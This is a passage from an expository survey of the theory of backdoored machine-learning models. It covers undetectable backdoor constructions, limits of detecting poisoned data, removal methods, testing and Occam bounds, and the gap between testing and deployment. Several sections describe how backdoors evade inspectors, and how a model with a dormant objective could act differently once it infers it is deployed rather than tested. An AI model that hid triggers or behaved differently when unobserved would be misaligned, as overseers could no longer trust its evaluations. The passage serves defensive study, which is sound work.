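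This fails for polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. These are networks of logic gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The key's owner can also make a "punctured" key, which works on every input except one and gives no usable clue to the output there. The second is an obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, no feasible test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

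The original function f is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. The backdoored function f* is also obfuscated, but it contains a key punctured at the trigger, along with the wrong answer for the trigger. A third obfuscated program, with the punctured key and the right answer, behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. This third program differs from f* only in one stored bit, and without the full key, no feasible test can reveal whether that bit is right. A defender with limited computing power therefore cannot distinguish f from f*.

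A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win the same game. If the inputs are 256 bits long and a million bits describe the circuit, then d is at most a million and ε is 2^−256. By the voting theorem, the defender would lose less than once in 10^69 games. The information needed to recognize the trigger is therefore available, but counting bits does not show that anyone can extract it. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, though trained networks are already hard to understand and could hide a trigger in a less formal way. A defender with the full key would win easily, so records of how a model was trained might help.

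A defender can protect some models with less computation than learning requires. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives its answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. The defender runs the tree once and flags the input if the tree reads at least 17 bits before reaching a leaf. A random input has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching any particular leaf that deep. Since there are at most 1,000 such leaves, fewer than 1 percent of ordinary inputs cause a false alarm.

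The check works because a tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same leaf. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that reaches those same two leaves, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees differ on fewer than one input in 10 billion, at least one of the leaves must be deep. The trigger is random and the original tree was fixed first, so the original leaf is probably shallow and the backdoored one must be deep.

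Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn decision trees from uniformly random examples alone. Even if one can, it would need many examples, while this check takes one run of the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the model computes its answer. They hope that mechanistic defences will work for other classes. However, a simple search for unusual internal activity can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from "the last two bits are both 1" on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so no gate has a rare pattern that would reveal the exception.

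*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries a different method of run-time detection, which measures how far trusted data can account for a model's output instead of analysing the model's internal activations. The paper tests it mainly on backdoors. The method is empirical and has no guarantee like the one for decision trees.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this for a collection of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first, so the defender wins by never flagging an input. The example is artificial, because evaluating these functions takes either an exponentially large table or an outside source of random answers.

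Finding a natural class with this property still appears to be an open problem. Christiano and colleagues proposed polynomial-size logical formulas as a candidate. No efficient algorithm can learn these formulas if computing discrete cube roots, a standard problem in number theory, is hard, but it is unknown whether an efficient defence exists.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) examines a related task, in which the defender queries a suspect function to build a clean replacement without first detecting a backdoor. This is useful only if it takes less work than learning the function from scratch. The paper cites a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that queries don't reduce the work if the method has to tolerate wrong labels and work for every distribution of inputs. A method that takes less work must therefore make assumptions about the distribution, as the decision-tree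 defence does in assuming that inputs are uniformly random.

### What each theory assumes about the attacker

Manoj and Blum's capacity depends on the data as well as the class, and the important distinction is between zero and one, because a single irrelevant set is enough for a backdoor. The VC dimension in the detection game covers everything the class can do, including what it needs for ordinary inputs, and the defender's guarantee weakens gradually as the dimension grows. For example, the linear classifier with 1,000 features has an excess capacity of zero on data that fill a convex region, so poisoning fails once there is enough clean data. The detection theorem still allows a failure rate of up to 15,000ε for this classifier, because the theorem must cover the worst distribution the attacker could choose.

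The attackers also have different powers. Manoj and Blum's attacker chooses the trigger and knows both the distribution and the correct classifier, but can only add examples to the training set of an honest learner. In Christiano and colleagues' detection game, the attacker controls the distribution and the whole function, but not the trigger. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a game in which the attacker chooses the test inputs, and finds that a defence still exists for every task of bounded VC dimension. But its attacker has less control over the model, so the result does not remove the need for a random trigger in the detection game.

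A dormant objective that arises in ordinary training fits neither theory well, because nobody has planted mislabelled examples and the trigger is not drawn at random. ARC expects such a model to change its behaviour when it infers that training is over. A defender who trained new models on its outputs might reproduce the objective in all of them, and the majority vote would be wrong. Other ways of finding a more "normal" function nearby could have the same problem if training favours such objectives.

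How well a defender can uncover a planted backdoor depends heavily on the attacker's method. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot create backdoors like the undetectable circuits. If training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule in the model, the training procedure has learned that rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. The circuit construction avoids this limit because its attacker writes the function directly.

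Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The defender had inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. In practice, such inputs might come from attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. The theorem doesn't help a defender who has never seen the trigger.

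## Proofs that a backdoored model cannot be told from a clean one

An inspector who has never seen a trigger can still examine the model and try to judge whether somebody has tampered with it. Theorists describe this as a game in which the inspector receives either a clean model or a backdoored one, each with probability one half, and has to say which it is. The inspector's advantage is the probability of flagging a backdoored model minus the probability of flagging a clean one. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, 0.1 means being right 55 percent of the time, and 1 means always being right.

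Five papers published between 2022 and 2026 prove that this advantage must be small in particular settings. How much each result matters depends on the models it covers and its definition of an honest model.

### Outsourced training

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the model approves it. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but random checks will miss the altered inputs because they are so rare.

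Their first theorem covers an inspector who can only query the model. Every classifier has a backdoored version for which nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input where the two differ. The two therefore have practically the same accuracy. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications cannot produce a new one without the key. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Such signatures require only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on these functions.

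An inspector who can read the model's code might notice the part that checks for the key. The second theorem deals with an inspector who sees everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers the company says it used, but it covers far fewer models. Its main case is random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through one layer of randomly chosen cosine functions and trains only what comes after. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, no feasible test can tell the tampered numbers from untampered ones. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find the grid point closest to the origin, other than the origin itself.

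Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, assuming that the planted clique problem is hard. The problem is to detect a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

Undetectable backdoors would be an obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input cannot fool it. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, and a trainer could undetectably backdoor that method. The trainer could then produce a classifier that small changes could fool on every input, and no feasible test could tell it from a robust one produced without the backdoor.

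According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later noticed that, in the Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. So although the tampering is undetectable, it gives the company no power that others lack.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result for an inspector who sees all the weights to networks of any depth, trained by any method. The extended result requires the developer to obfuscate the finished network before releasing it, which a company might do to protect trade secrets or private training data. It compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has gone through the same obfuscator.

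The theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, the kind of program rewriting that Christiano and colleagues used in their result on run-time detection. As in the query-only theorem, people who have seen doctored inputs cannot make new ones. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the method to language models. Text has no insignificant digits to adjust, so they assume a steganographic function that can hide the necessary signal in a prompt.

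A buyer can avoid this problem by refusing obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove the same result for every training method without a similar restriction. Current methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are also far too inefficient for real networks, so the threat is theoretical for now.

### No universal detector of poisoned data

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who replaces some of the training examples and an inspector who must tell, from the trained model and some clean examples, whether this has happened. The paper proves, without any cryptographic assumption, that the task can be impossible even for a better-informed inspector, who sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data.

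A universal detector has to work for every clean distribution and every poisoned one, as long as the two are far enough apart. Let A be the number of different training examples that could exist, and let the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples be at least 1 − β. For large A, a detector with an error rate of at most α needs a training set of at least about

√(βA × ln(1/(2α)))

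examples. If A is infinite, no universal detector can do better than a coin toss.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from A possibilities, while the attacker draws only from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Until an example appears twice, both datasets are lists of distinct random items and cannot be told apart. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

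Pichler and colleagues calculate how many training examples a universal detector would need for an error rate of 10 percent and β = 0.001. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each described by 3,072 bytes, so there are 256^3072 possible pictures. The detector would need more than 10^3697 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For black-and-white images of handwritten digits, it would need 10^116. The requirement can be met only for the smallest tables of data. For the Iris dataset, which lists measurements of 150 flowers, the detector would need about 60 examples.

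They also prove a bound that guarantees detection when A is small. With 100 possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, about 3.8 million training examples are enough for an error rate of 10 percent under their formula.

Real photographs differ greatly from random arrays of pixels, and a detector that exploits this can work. The theorem implies only that some combination of clean data and attack will defeat it. Pichler and colleagues conclude that designers should state which attacks and data their detectors are meant for. They also found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they raise false alarms on clean ones.

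The theorem is compatible with Kaneko's result on poisoned labels, which concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from labelled examples, not detecting that one exists.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves an undetectability result for image classifiers of the kinds people download and use, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The inspector sees all the weights, can sample from the data distribution and knows the attack method, but not the attacker's random choices.

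The proof assumes that a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard. The problem is to decide whether a cloud of random points in many dimensions is round or slightly stretched in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. If Sparse PCA is hard, the advantage of every feasible inspector shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

The theorem compares the backdoored model with a clean reference, which Choudhary and colleagues make by adding a little random noise to some weights of a benign model. They do not use an ordinarily trained model as the reference because nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that training produces. They argue that the noisy copy is clean because it makes the same decisions as the original. In their tests, its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the original's, and the two models agreed on 97.2 to 99.97 percent of images.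 A detector that catches the backdoored model must therefore also flag harmless noisy copies.

In practice, that may be acceptable. Developers do not normally add such noise before they publish a model, so an inspector could reject every model that shows signs of it and would rarely turn away an honest supplier. The theorem does not show that the noise itself is hard to notice. Anyone who has the original model can also see which weights have changed, but not whether the change includes a backdoor.

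Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on nine combinations of network and dataset, with ten runs of each. The trigger worked on an average of 61 to 99.6 percent of images, depending on the combination. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of only 0.12. One of them, FeatureRE, flagged either every model or none in most cases. Another, UNICORN, reached an advantage of 0.5 on two combinations but did much worse on most others.

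A plain accuracy test might have done better. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 9.1 points in the full results, although the range in the abstract is 1.5 to 8. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 86.8 percent to an average of 78.3, while the noisy clean copies stayed at 86.8 and varied by less than a point. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could have picked out most of the backdoored copies. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies as layers grow without limit and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. The vision transformers lost no more than 1.4 points, so the same test would have been much less useful for them.

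### Statistical undetectability

None of the computational results rules out that an inspector with enough computing power could tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues do rule this out for their networks, which have a fixed random first layer and later layers that may not stretch or shrink distances too much. The first layer is a matrix that turns n inputs into a much smaller number of outputs, m. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

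Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n), which limits how well any inspector who sees all the weights can tell them apart. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 1,000, the limit is about 0.03, so the inspector is right at most about 51.6 percent of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that this limit is nearly exact, because a simple test comes close to it. The test sums the squares of all the numbers in the matrix. In the example, the sum for an honest matrix averages one billion and varies by about 45,000 from matrix to matrix. The average for a backdoored matrix is about 1,000 lower, a difference far too small to notice in one model. If a supplier delivered many models with independent backdoors, the difference would accumulate and reach three standard deviations after roughly 18,000 models.

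For any input, the trainer can find a different input that the network maps to almost the same output, and the match gets exponentially closer as n/m grows. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can feasibly find even one pair that matches nearly as well. Such collisions could cause false matches in a system that compares images. The theorem does not let the trainer make the network produce an arbitrary output or switch to another goal. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer proves that it trained a model by revealing a collision no one else could have found.

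The conditions exclude many ordinary networks. A standard classifier ends by reducing its internal signals to a few class scores, which breaks the rule against squeezing distances. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. Its first layer reduces 784 inputs to 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57, too large to give a useful guarantee. In separate tests on single matrices, the trainer's matches were roughly a billion times closer than those standard algorithms found. The statistical theorem does not cover backdoors that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think no feasible test would detect them, but have not proved it.

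### Why the size of the file hardly matters

In the example with a million inputs, the random matrix has a billion entries of 16 bits each, so it takes up 16 billion bits with or without a backdoor. The backdoor does not have to displace anything, because an honest matrix of this kind almost certainly has collisions too, but the trainer of the backdoored model knows one. The trainer keeps the key, which is about a million bits long, outside the file.

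Whether the model is backdoored is one bit of information, because the two cases are equally likely. The mutual information between that bit and the whole file, measured in bits, cannot exceed the total variation distance. A 16-billion-bit matrix therefore contains at most about 0.03 bits of information about whether it has been tampered with. Measuring the network's storage capacity more accurately would not change this bound.

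If a backdoor is only computationally undetectable, the model's file may contain enough information to show that the model has one, but, as in run-time detection, nobody can feasibly extract that information. Pichler and colleagues' theorem does depend on a count, the number of possible training examples, but a larger number helps the attacker.

### Tampering and ordinary training

All five results assume that someone is trying to deceive the inspector. In the cryptographic ones, the attacker also draws a secret at random and makes the altered model resemble a chosen clean distribution. Nobody designs a dormant objective that arises in ordinary training, and these theorems do not establish whether it would leave obvious traces in the weights or none. They also do not show that gradient descent would ever produce an undetectable structure by itself.

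How the secret enters the model also matters. Kaneko lists several routes, including the labels of training examples, the random numbers used in training and direct changes to the weights. The Fourier and random-matrix backdoors use the random numbers, and the image-classifier backdoor changes the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker who can only poison data could achieve undetectability in their sense, because statistical methods already find traces of such attacks.

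The theorems show that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, no feasible inspection method can guarantee for all kinds of models that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors. This result does not directly apply to a developer who trained the model and kept the records.

### How secure the assumptions are

The query-only theorem requires only that one-way functions exist, which is the safest of the assumptions involved. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a much stronger assumption, though cryptographers have candidate constructions based on well-studied problems. The hardness of Sparse PCA follows from the planted clique conjecture, which most specialists believe, but known algorithms for Sparse PCA run faster than exponential time. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is therefore weaker than the usual guarantees in cryptography, where an inspector's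 advantage is too small to matter in practice.

The Fourier and random-matrix results depend on the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. AI systems have recently become good at finding weaknesses in this area. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that a model working with one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme then being considered as a US standard.

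That attack does not refute the assumptions used here. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem, finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another. The attack also only halves the key strength. A key that should have taken 2^128 steps to break would take about 2^64, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with key length, so doubling the length would restore the margin. The theorems on backdoors assume only that no algorithm solves their lattice problems in polynomial time. But the attack does show that experts can miss a serious weakness despite years of review, so anyone who relied on a particular network size for security would have reason to leave a wide margin.

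If the lattice problems turned out to be easy, the proof for random Fourier features would no longer rule out detection. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor would remain undetectable, because the closeness of the two distributions does not depend on any assumption. But outsiders might be able to find the same kind of collisions in both honest and backdoored networks, in which case the trainer's key would no longer give an advantage.

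### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent it or make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client who outsources training could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Because their white-box backdoors tamper only with random numbers, the client would also have to supply those numbers or obtain them from a group of servers with at least one honest member. This should also stop the random-matrix backdoor, since a trainer who doesn't choose the matrix has no easier way to find a collision than anyone else. Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than training alone. The client and the company must also agree on an algorithm, which is hard if the client is paying for the company's expertise in designing one.

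Further training takes fewer resources but doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors based on signatures can survive gradient descent. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the altered layers of their classifiers on a clean sample 1 percent the size of the training set. After 20 passes, the trigger's success rate fell from 80 to 3 percent for ResNet-18 on pictures of house numbers, but stayed above 99 percent for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images recovered quickly in many cases, which could mislead a user into thinking that the backdoor was gone too.

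Another option is to add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers over many noisy versions. This can stop a small change to the input from triggering the backdoor, but only if the user knows roughly how small the change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and enough noise to block that may ruin the answers to ordinary inputs.

For some tasks, the structure of the correct answers lets a user find the answer for a suspicious input without running the model on it. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer is yes if a certain fixed set of positions contains an odd number of ones. The model is right on 99 percent of all strings, but a backdoor makes it wrong on the string the user needs answered. The user flips a random selection of that string's bits and runs the model on the result, then runs it on a second string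 that has ones exactly where the flips were. The correct answer for the original string is yes if exactly one of these two answers is yes.

Each question taken alone is a completely random string, so the attacker cannot arrange for it to trigger the backdoor. Both answers are right at least 98 percent of the time. Repeating this nine times and taking a majority vote brings the chance of error below one in a million, even for an input that the attacker chose, but the user never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

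*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* develops this principle, which computer scientists call random self-reducibility, into defences that only need to query the model. They require the true answers, which the attacker does not control, to be close to a function with suitable structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The model itself does not have to meet this condition. Tasks such as recognizing a face or writing a paragraph have no known structure of this kind.

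A defender can also spend more computation on each input after it arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model. A defence succeeds if it answers most of these inputs correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. They prove that, for every classification task a machine can learn with moderate resources, either a defender can withstand every attacker whose computing power is below roughly the square root of the defender's, or an attacker can fool every defender whose computing power is below roughly the square root of the attacker's.

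For tasks with many acceptable answers, such as generating text, they prove that a defender who reacts to the input can do strictly better than one who relies on any fixed model. In a task they construct, a defender who trains on about a million examples and obtains about a thousand more once the questions arrive can resist attackers who have about a million examples. If the defender has to publish a fixed model and rely on it alone, an attacker with only a few thousand examples, multiplied by some logarithmic factors, can defeat it, even though the defender trained on about a million.

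The constructed task is artificial and requires several advanced cryptographic tools. The theorem assumes that the defender trains the model honestly, so it does not cover a model that an attacker has already backdoored. It supports the idea that extra computation at run time can protect a system when inspecting a fixed model in advance cannot, but nobody has turned it into a defence against the undetectable backdoors described here.

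## What observed behaviour can rule out

An inspector who learns nothing from a model's weights can still run the model on many inputs and watch what it does. If the behaviour of concern never appears, enough runs can show that it is rare on inputs of the kind tried, but no number of runs can prove that it is absent. The number of runs needed to show that it is rare does not depend on the size of the model.

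### Fixed tests

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction ε of the inputs from some source, and the tester recognizes misbehaviour when it happens. One random input misses it with probability 1 − ε. All of m independent inputs miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep that below a chosen failure chance η, it is enough to run

m = ln(1/η)/ε

tests. For a failure chance of 5 percent, ln 20 is about 3, so catching behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs takes about 3 million tests. For 1 percent it takes 4.6 million. For a backdoor with a single 40-bit trigger, the formula gives 3.3 trillion random tests. That is three times the number of possible inputs, so it would be cheaper to try each input once.

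A model with a failure rate of one in a million or more has at most a 5 percent chance of passing 3 million tests without a failure. A model that passes could still have a failure rate of one in ten million, which would mean 100 failures a day in a service that handles a billion requests a day.

The formula has no term for the number of parameters, the architecture or the training method. A fixed model misbehaves on a fixed set of inputs, and only the size of that set matters. But the formula applies only if the developer did not use the test inputs to produce the model. If a developer retrains on the failures and repeats the same tests, a second run without failures is much weaker evidence.

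A developer who chooses among several models needs more tests than one who evaluates a single model. If the developer runs the same m tests on k models and releases one that passes, the chance that some model with a failure rate above ε passes by luck is at most k × e^(−εm). Keeping this bound at or below η requires at least ln(k/η)/ε tests per model. With a thousand candidates, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million at 95 percent confidence takes 9.9 million tests per model, compared with 3 million for a single candidate.

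### Training data as evidence

Training picks one model from an enormous number of candidates, and it uses the training data to do so. If C bits are enough to describe the model, there are at most 2^C candidates. Putting k = 2^C into the last formula gives the Occam bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that makes no errors on n training examples has an error rate on new examples from the same source of at most

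(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

The name refers to Occam's razor, because a shorter description gives a stronger guarantee.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the measured storage of 3.6 bits per parameter gives C = 3.6 × 10^11 bits. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 percent at 95 percent confidence then takes about 2.5 × 10^13 training examples, while about 300 held-out tests give the same guarantee. The ratio of training examples to tests is about 83 billion to one, whatever error rate the developer wants to rule out.

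Even that value of C is generous, because using it requires actually compressing the model to that size, by a method chosen before seeing the data. For the uncompressed 200-gigabyte file, the number of examples needed rises to 1.1 × 10^14. The Occam bound has to allow for a model that has memorised the right answer to every training example and is wrong about everything else, a possibility that held-out tests exclude directly.

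Real language models never predict their training text perfectly, so theorists use a version that limits the gap between training error and true error. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic form: the gap is at most √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n). Because this limit shrinks only with the square root of n, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 percent in the example requires about 1.2 × 10^15 independent examples.

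They then proved a variant that counts single tokens instead of whole documents, and applied it to models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with weights compressed to 2–4 bits each and a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds guaranteed better performance than random guessing, which earlier bounds had done only for models compressed so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text. The guarantee covers newly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training data, but not new contexts.

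Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound further. In their typical case, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and each parameter takes 3 bits. Its average loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above its training loss of about 2 (a nat is 1.44 bits), while random guessing would give a loss of about 11. Their bounds improve as models grow because the ratio of parameters to tokens stays the same, the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding the weights increases the loss less.

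A limit on average loss is nearly useless for ruling out rare behaviour. If a model went badly wrong on one token in a million, adding 11 nats of loss each time, its average loss would rise by 0.000011 nats, about 1/160,000 of the margin in the bound.

### From testing to deployment

Held-out tests give a guarantee only for inputs from the same source as the tests. Let P be the distribution of test inputs and Q the distribution of inputs in deployment. For a given model, let A be the set of inputs on which it misbehaves, so that its failure rates are P(A) in testing and Q(A) in deployment. Since A is an event, these two rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q:

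Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q).

The argument uses the model only to define the set A, so the inequality holds for any model, whether a lookup table or a superintelligent system, including models that choose their answers partly at random. No tighter limit holds for every model, because a model that misbehaves on exactly the inputs that are more likely in deployment than in testing reaches this one.

The bound on the deployment failure rate is the test failure rate plus the distance, so a small mismatch can outweigh a very good test result. If tests put the failure rate below one in a million but the distance is 0.01, the guarantee is only that the deployment failure rate is at most about 1 percent. For a service with a billion requests a day, that allows 10 million failures a day. To keep the deployment guarantee near one in a million, the distance also has to be about one in a million.

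Very few real tests come that close. If 1 percent of users mention an event that happened after testing ended, the distance is at least 0.01. If every input includes the date, the distance is 1 and the inequality gives no information. When an AI agent works for hours, the relevant input is the whole session, and many small differences between simulated and real sessions can add up to make the two reliably distinguishable, just as 10,000 tosses can reveal that a coin is slightly biased.

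The distance is also hard to measure. If a program can guess with 60 percent accuracy whether an input came from testing or deployment, the distance must be at least 0.2. But if the program fails, a better one might succeed. Suppose that inputs are 80-bit strings and that a secret random rule assigns half of them to testing and half to deployment. The distance is then 1, and a model that contained the rule could tell from a single input whether it was being tested or deployed. Someone who does not know the rule sees two lists of random strings, and the only clue is that no string appears on both. As in the birthday problem, noticing this takes roughly 2^40 samples, or about a trillion.

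A developer can avoid most of the mismatch by drawing the tests at random from real traffic, as long as the traffic stays the same. Another approach is to limit the ratio between the probabilities of inputs in deployment and in testing, instead of the difference. If no set of inputs is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, and 30 million clean tests would be enough to bound it below one in a million. Inputs with a new date break this condition too, because their probability in testing was zero.

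### Evaluators who see only outputs

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluator's estimate of average loss in deployment can be when test inputs rarely contain the trigger. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share q of deployment inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is tested on data with little snow, but its owner drives only in a snowy region. Losses run from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs.

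If a passive evaluator estimates a model's risk by running it on m random test inputs, the worst-case expected error is at least (qL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where ε is the chance that a test hits the trigger. The proof compares a safe model with one that has the trigger. Their risks differ by qL, but they give identical answers unless a test hits the trigger, so until then the evaluator has to guess between the two risks. Half of those guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess is off by at least qL/2. With L = 1, q = 0.1 and ε equal to one in a million, the two risks differ by 0.1, and the minimum expected error is about 0.023 after 100,000 tests and about 0.0012 after 3 million.

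An adaptive evaluator chooses each question based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this does not help if a random rule decides which inputs are triggers, so that every input has the same chance ε of being one. The chance of finding a trigger in m questions is at most mε, and the expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This result is much weaker than the passive one, because under a random rule triggers are on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so the risk that the evaluator fails to measure is only about ε. Both theorems need only elementary probability and hold even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power.

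A third theorem restores the gap between testing and deployment with a trapdoor one-way function, which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly reverse. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x. A random pair satisfies this with probability 2^−n, where n is the length of x in bits. In deployment, whoever supplies the inputs uses the key to find a matching π for every x, so every input is a trigger. No feasible evaluator can distinguish the model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

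The theorem also assumes that the evaluator cannot compute f. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick any π and calculate f(π) to get a working trigger. The digital signatures in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction do not have this weakness. If the evaluator sees only outputs, the cryptography is unnecessary. A random 256-bit password that the deployment environment attaches to every input has the same effect, since m questions find it with probability at most m/2^256, however much computing power the evaluator has.

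Srivastava also considers a probe that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether a trigger is active. If the probe is right with probability α₁ when a trigger is active and α₀ when none is, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. The paper gives a sample size of 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) for estimating deployment risk to within r with failure probability η. With a probe that is right 90 percent of the time in both cases, estimating the risk to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence would take about 1.5 million samples.

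That many samples would have to come from deployment as well as from testing. An evaluator who has deployment samples and can recognize a bad output does not need a probe, because running the model on about 18,000 of those samples and averaging the losses gives the same accuracy. The paper's correction for the probe's mistakes also fails when triggers are rare. If 1 percent of inputs are triggers and only those inputs cause a loss, of 1 each, the formula puts the average loss on triggers at about 0.09 instead of 1. The stated sample size is therefore unreliable in the case that matters most. If a backdoor is undetectable from the model's weights, there may be no feasible probe that is good enough.

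Srivastava's theorems concern models built to be as hard to test as possible, and they do not imply that ordinary training produces such models.

### Counting mistakes instead of tests

Testing ends when deployment begins, so a model can still behave in ways that depend on differences between the two. Supervision can instead continue during deployment. Each time a supervisor reveals the right action, the learner can discard every hypothesis that predicted a different one. This can limit the total number of mistakes without any assumption about where the inputs come from.

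The simplest method is the halving algorithm. The learner starts with N hypotheses about the right behaviour, one of which is true. On each input it follows the majority of the hypotheses that have made no error so far. If the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses are wrong and the learner drops them. The true one always remains, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or at most 29 for a billion hypotheses. If the right behaviour is one of the rules that fit into 800 bits, the learner makes at most 800 mistakes, even if an adversary chooses every input after seeing all the earlier answers.

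The hypotheses can have different weights. If the true hypothesis starts with a share w of the total weight and the learner follows the weighted majority, the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. If w = 2^(−L), where L is the true hypothesis's description length in bits, the limit is L mistakes. This limit does not depend on how far the inputs shift in total variation distance, because the learner keeps learning after they change.

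An infinite class of rules can allow unlimited mistakes even when its VC dimension is finite. The rules "yes to every number above t" have a VC dimension of 1, but an adversary can force endless mistakes by always asking about a number for which both answers are still possible. The largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner is called the Littlestone dimension, and for these rules it is infinite. If t has to be a 16-bit number, there are only 65,536 rules, and the halving algorithm makes at most 16 mistakes.

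The halving algorithm limits how many mistakes occur but not when they occur. All 29 mistakes could come after ten years without one, if most of the surviving hypotheses are wrong about the same rare situations.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and asks before it acts. Each of the learner's hypotheses about the demonstrator starts with a prior weight and gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take next, given everything that has happened so far. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

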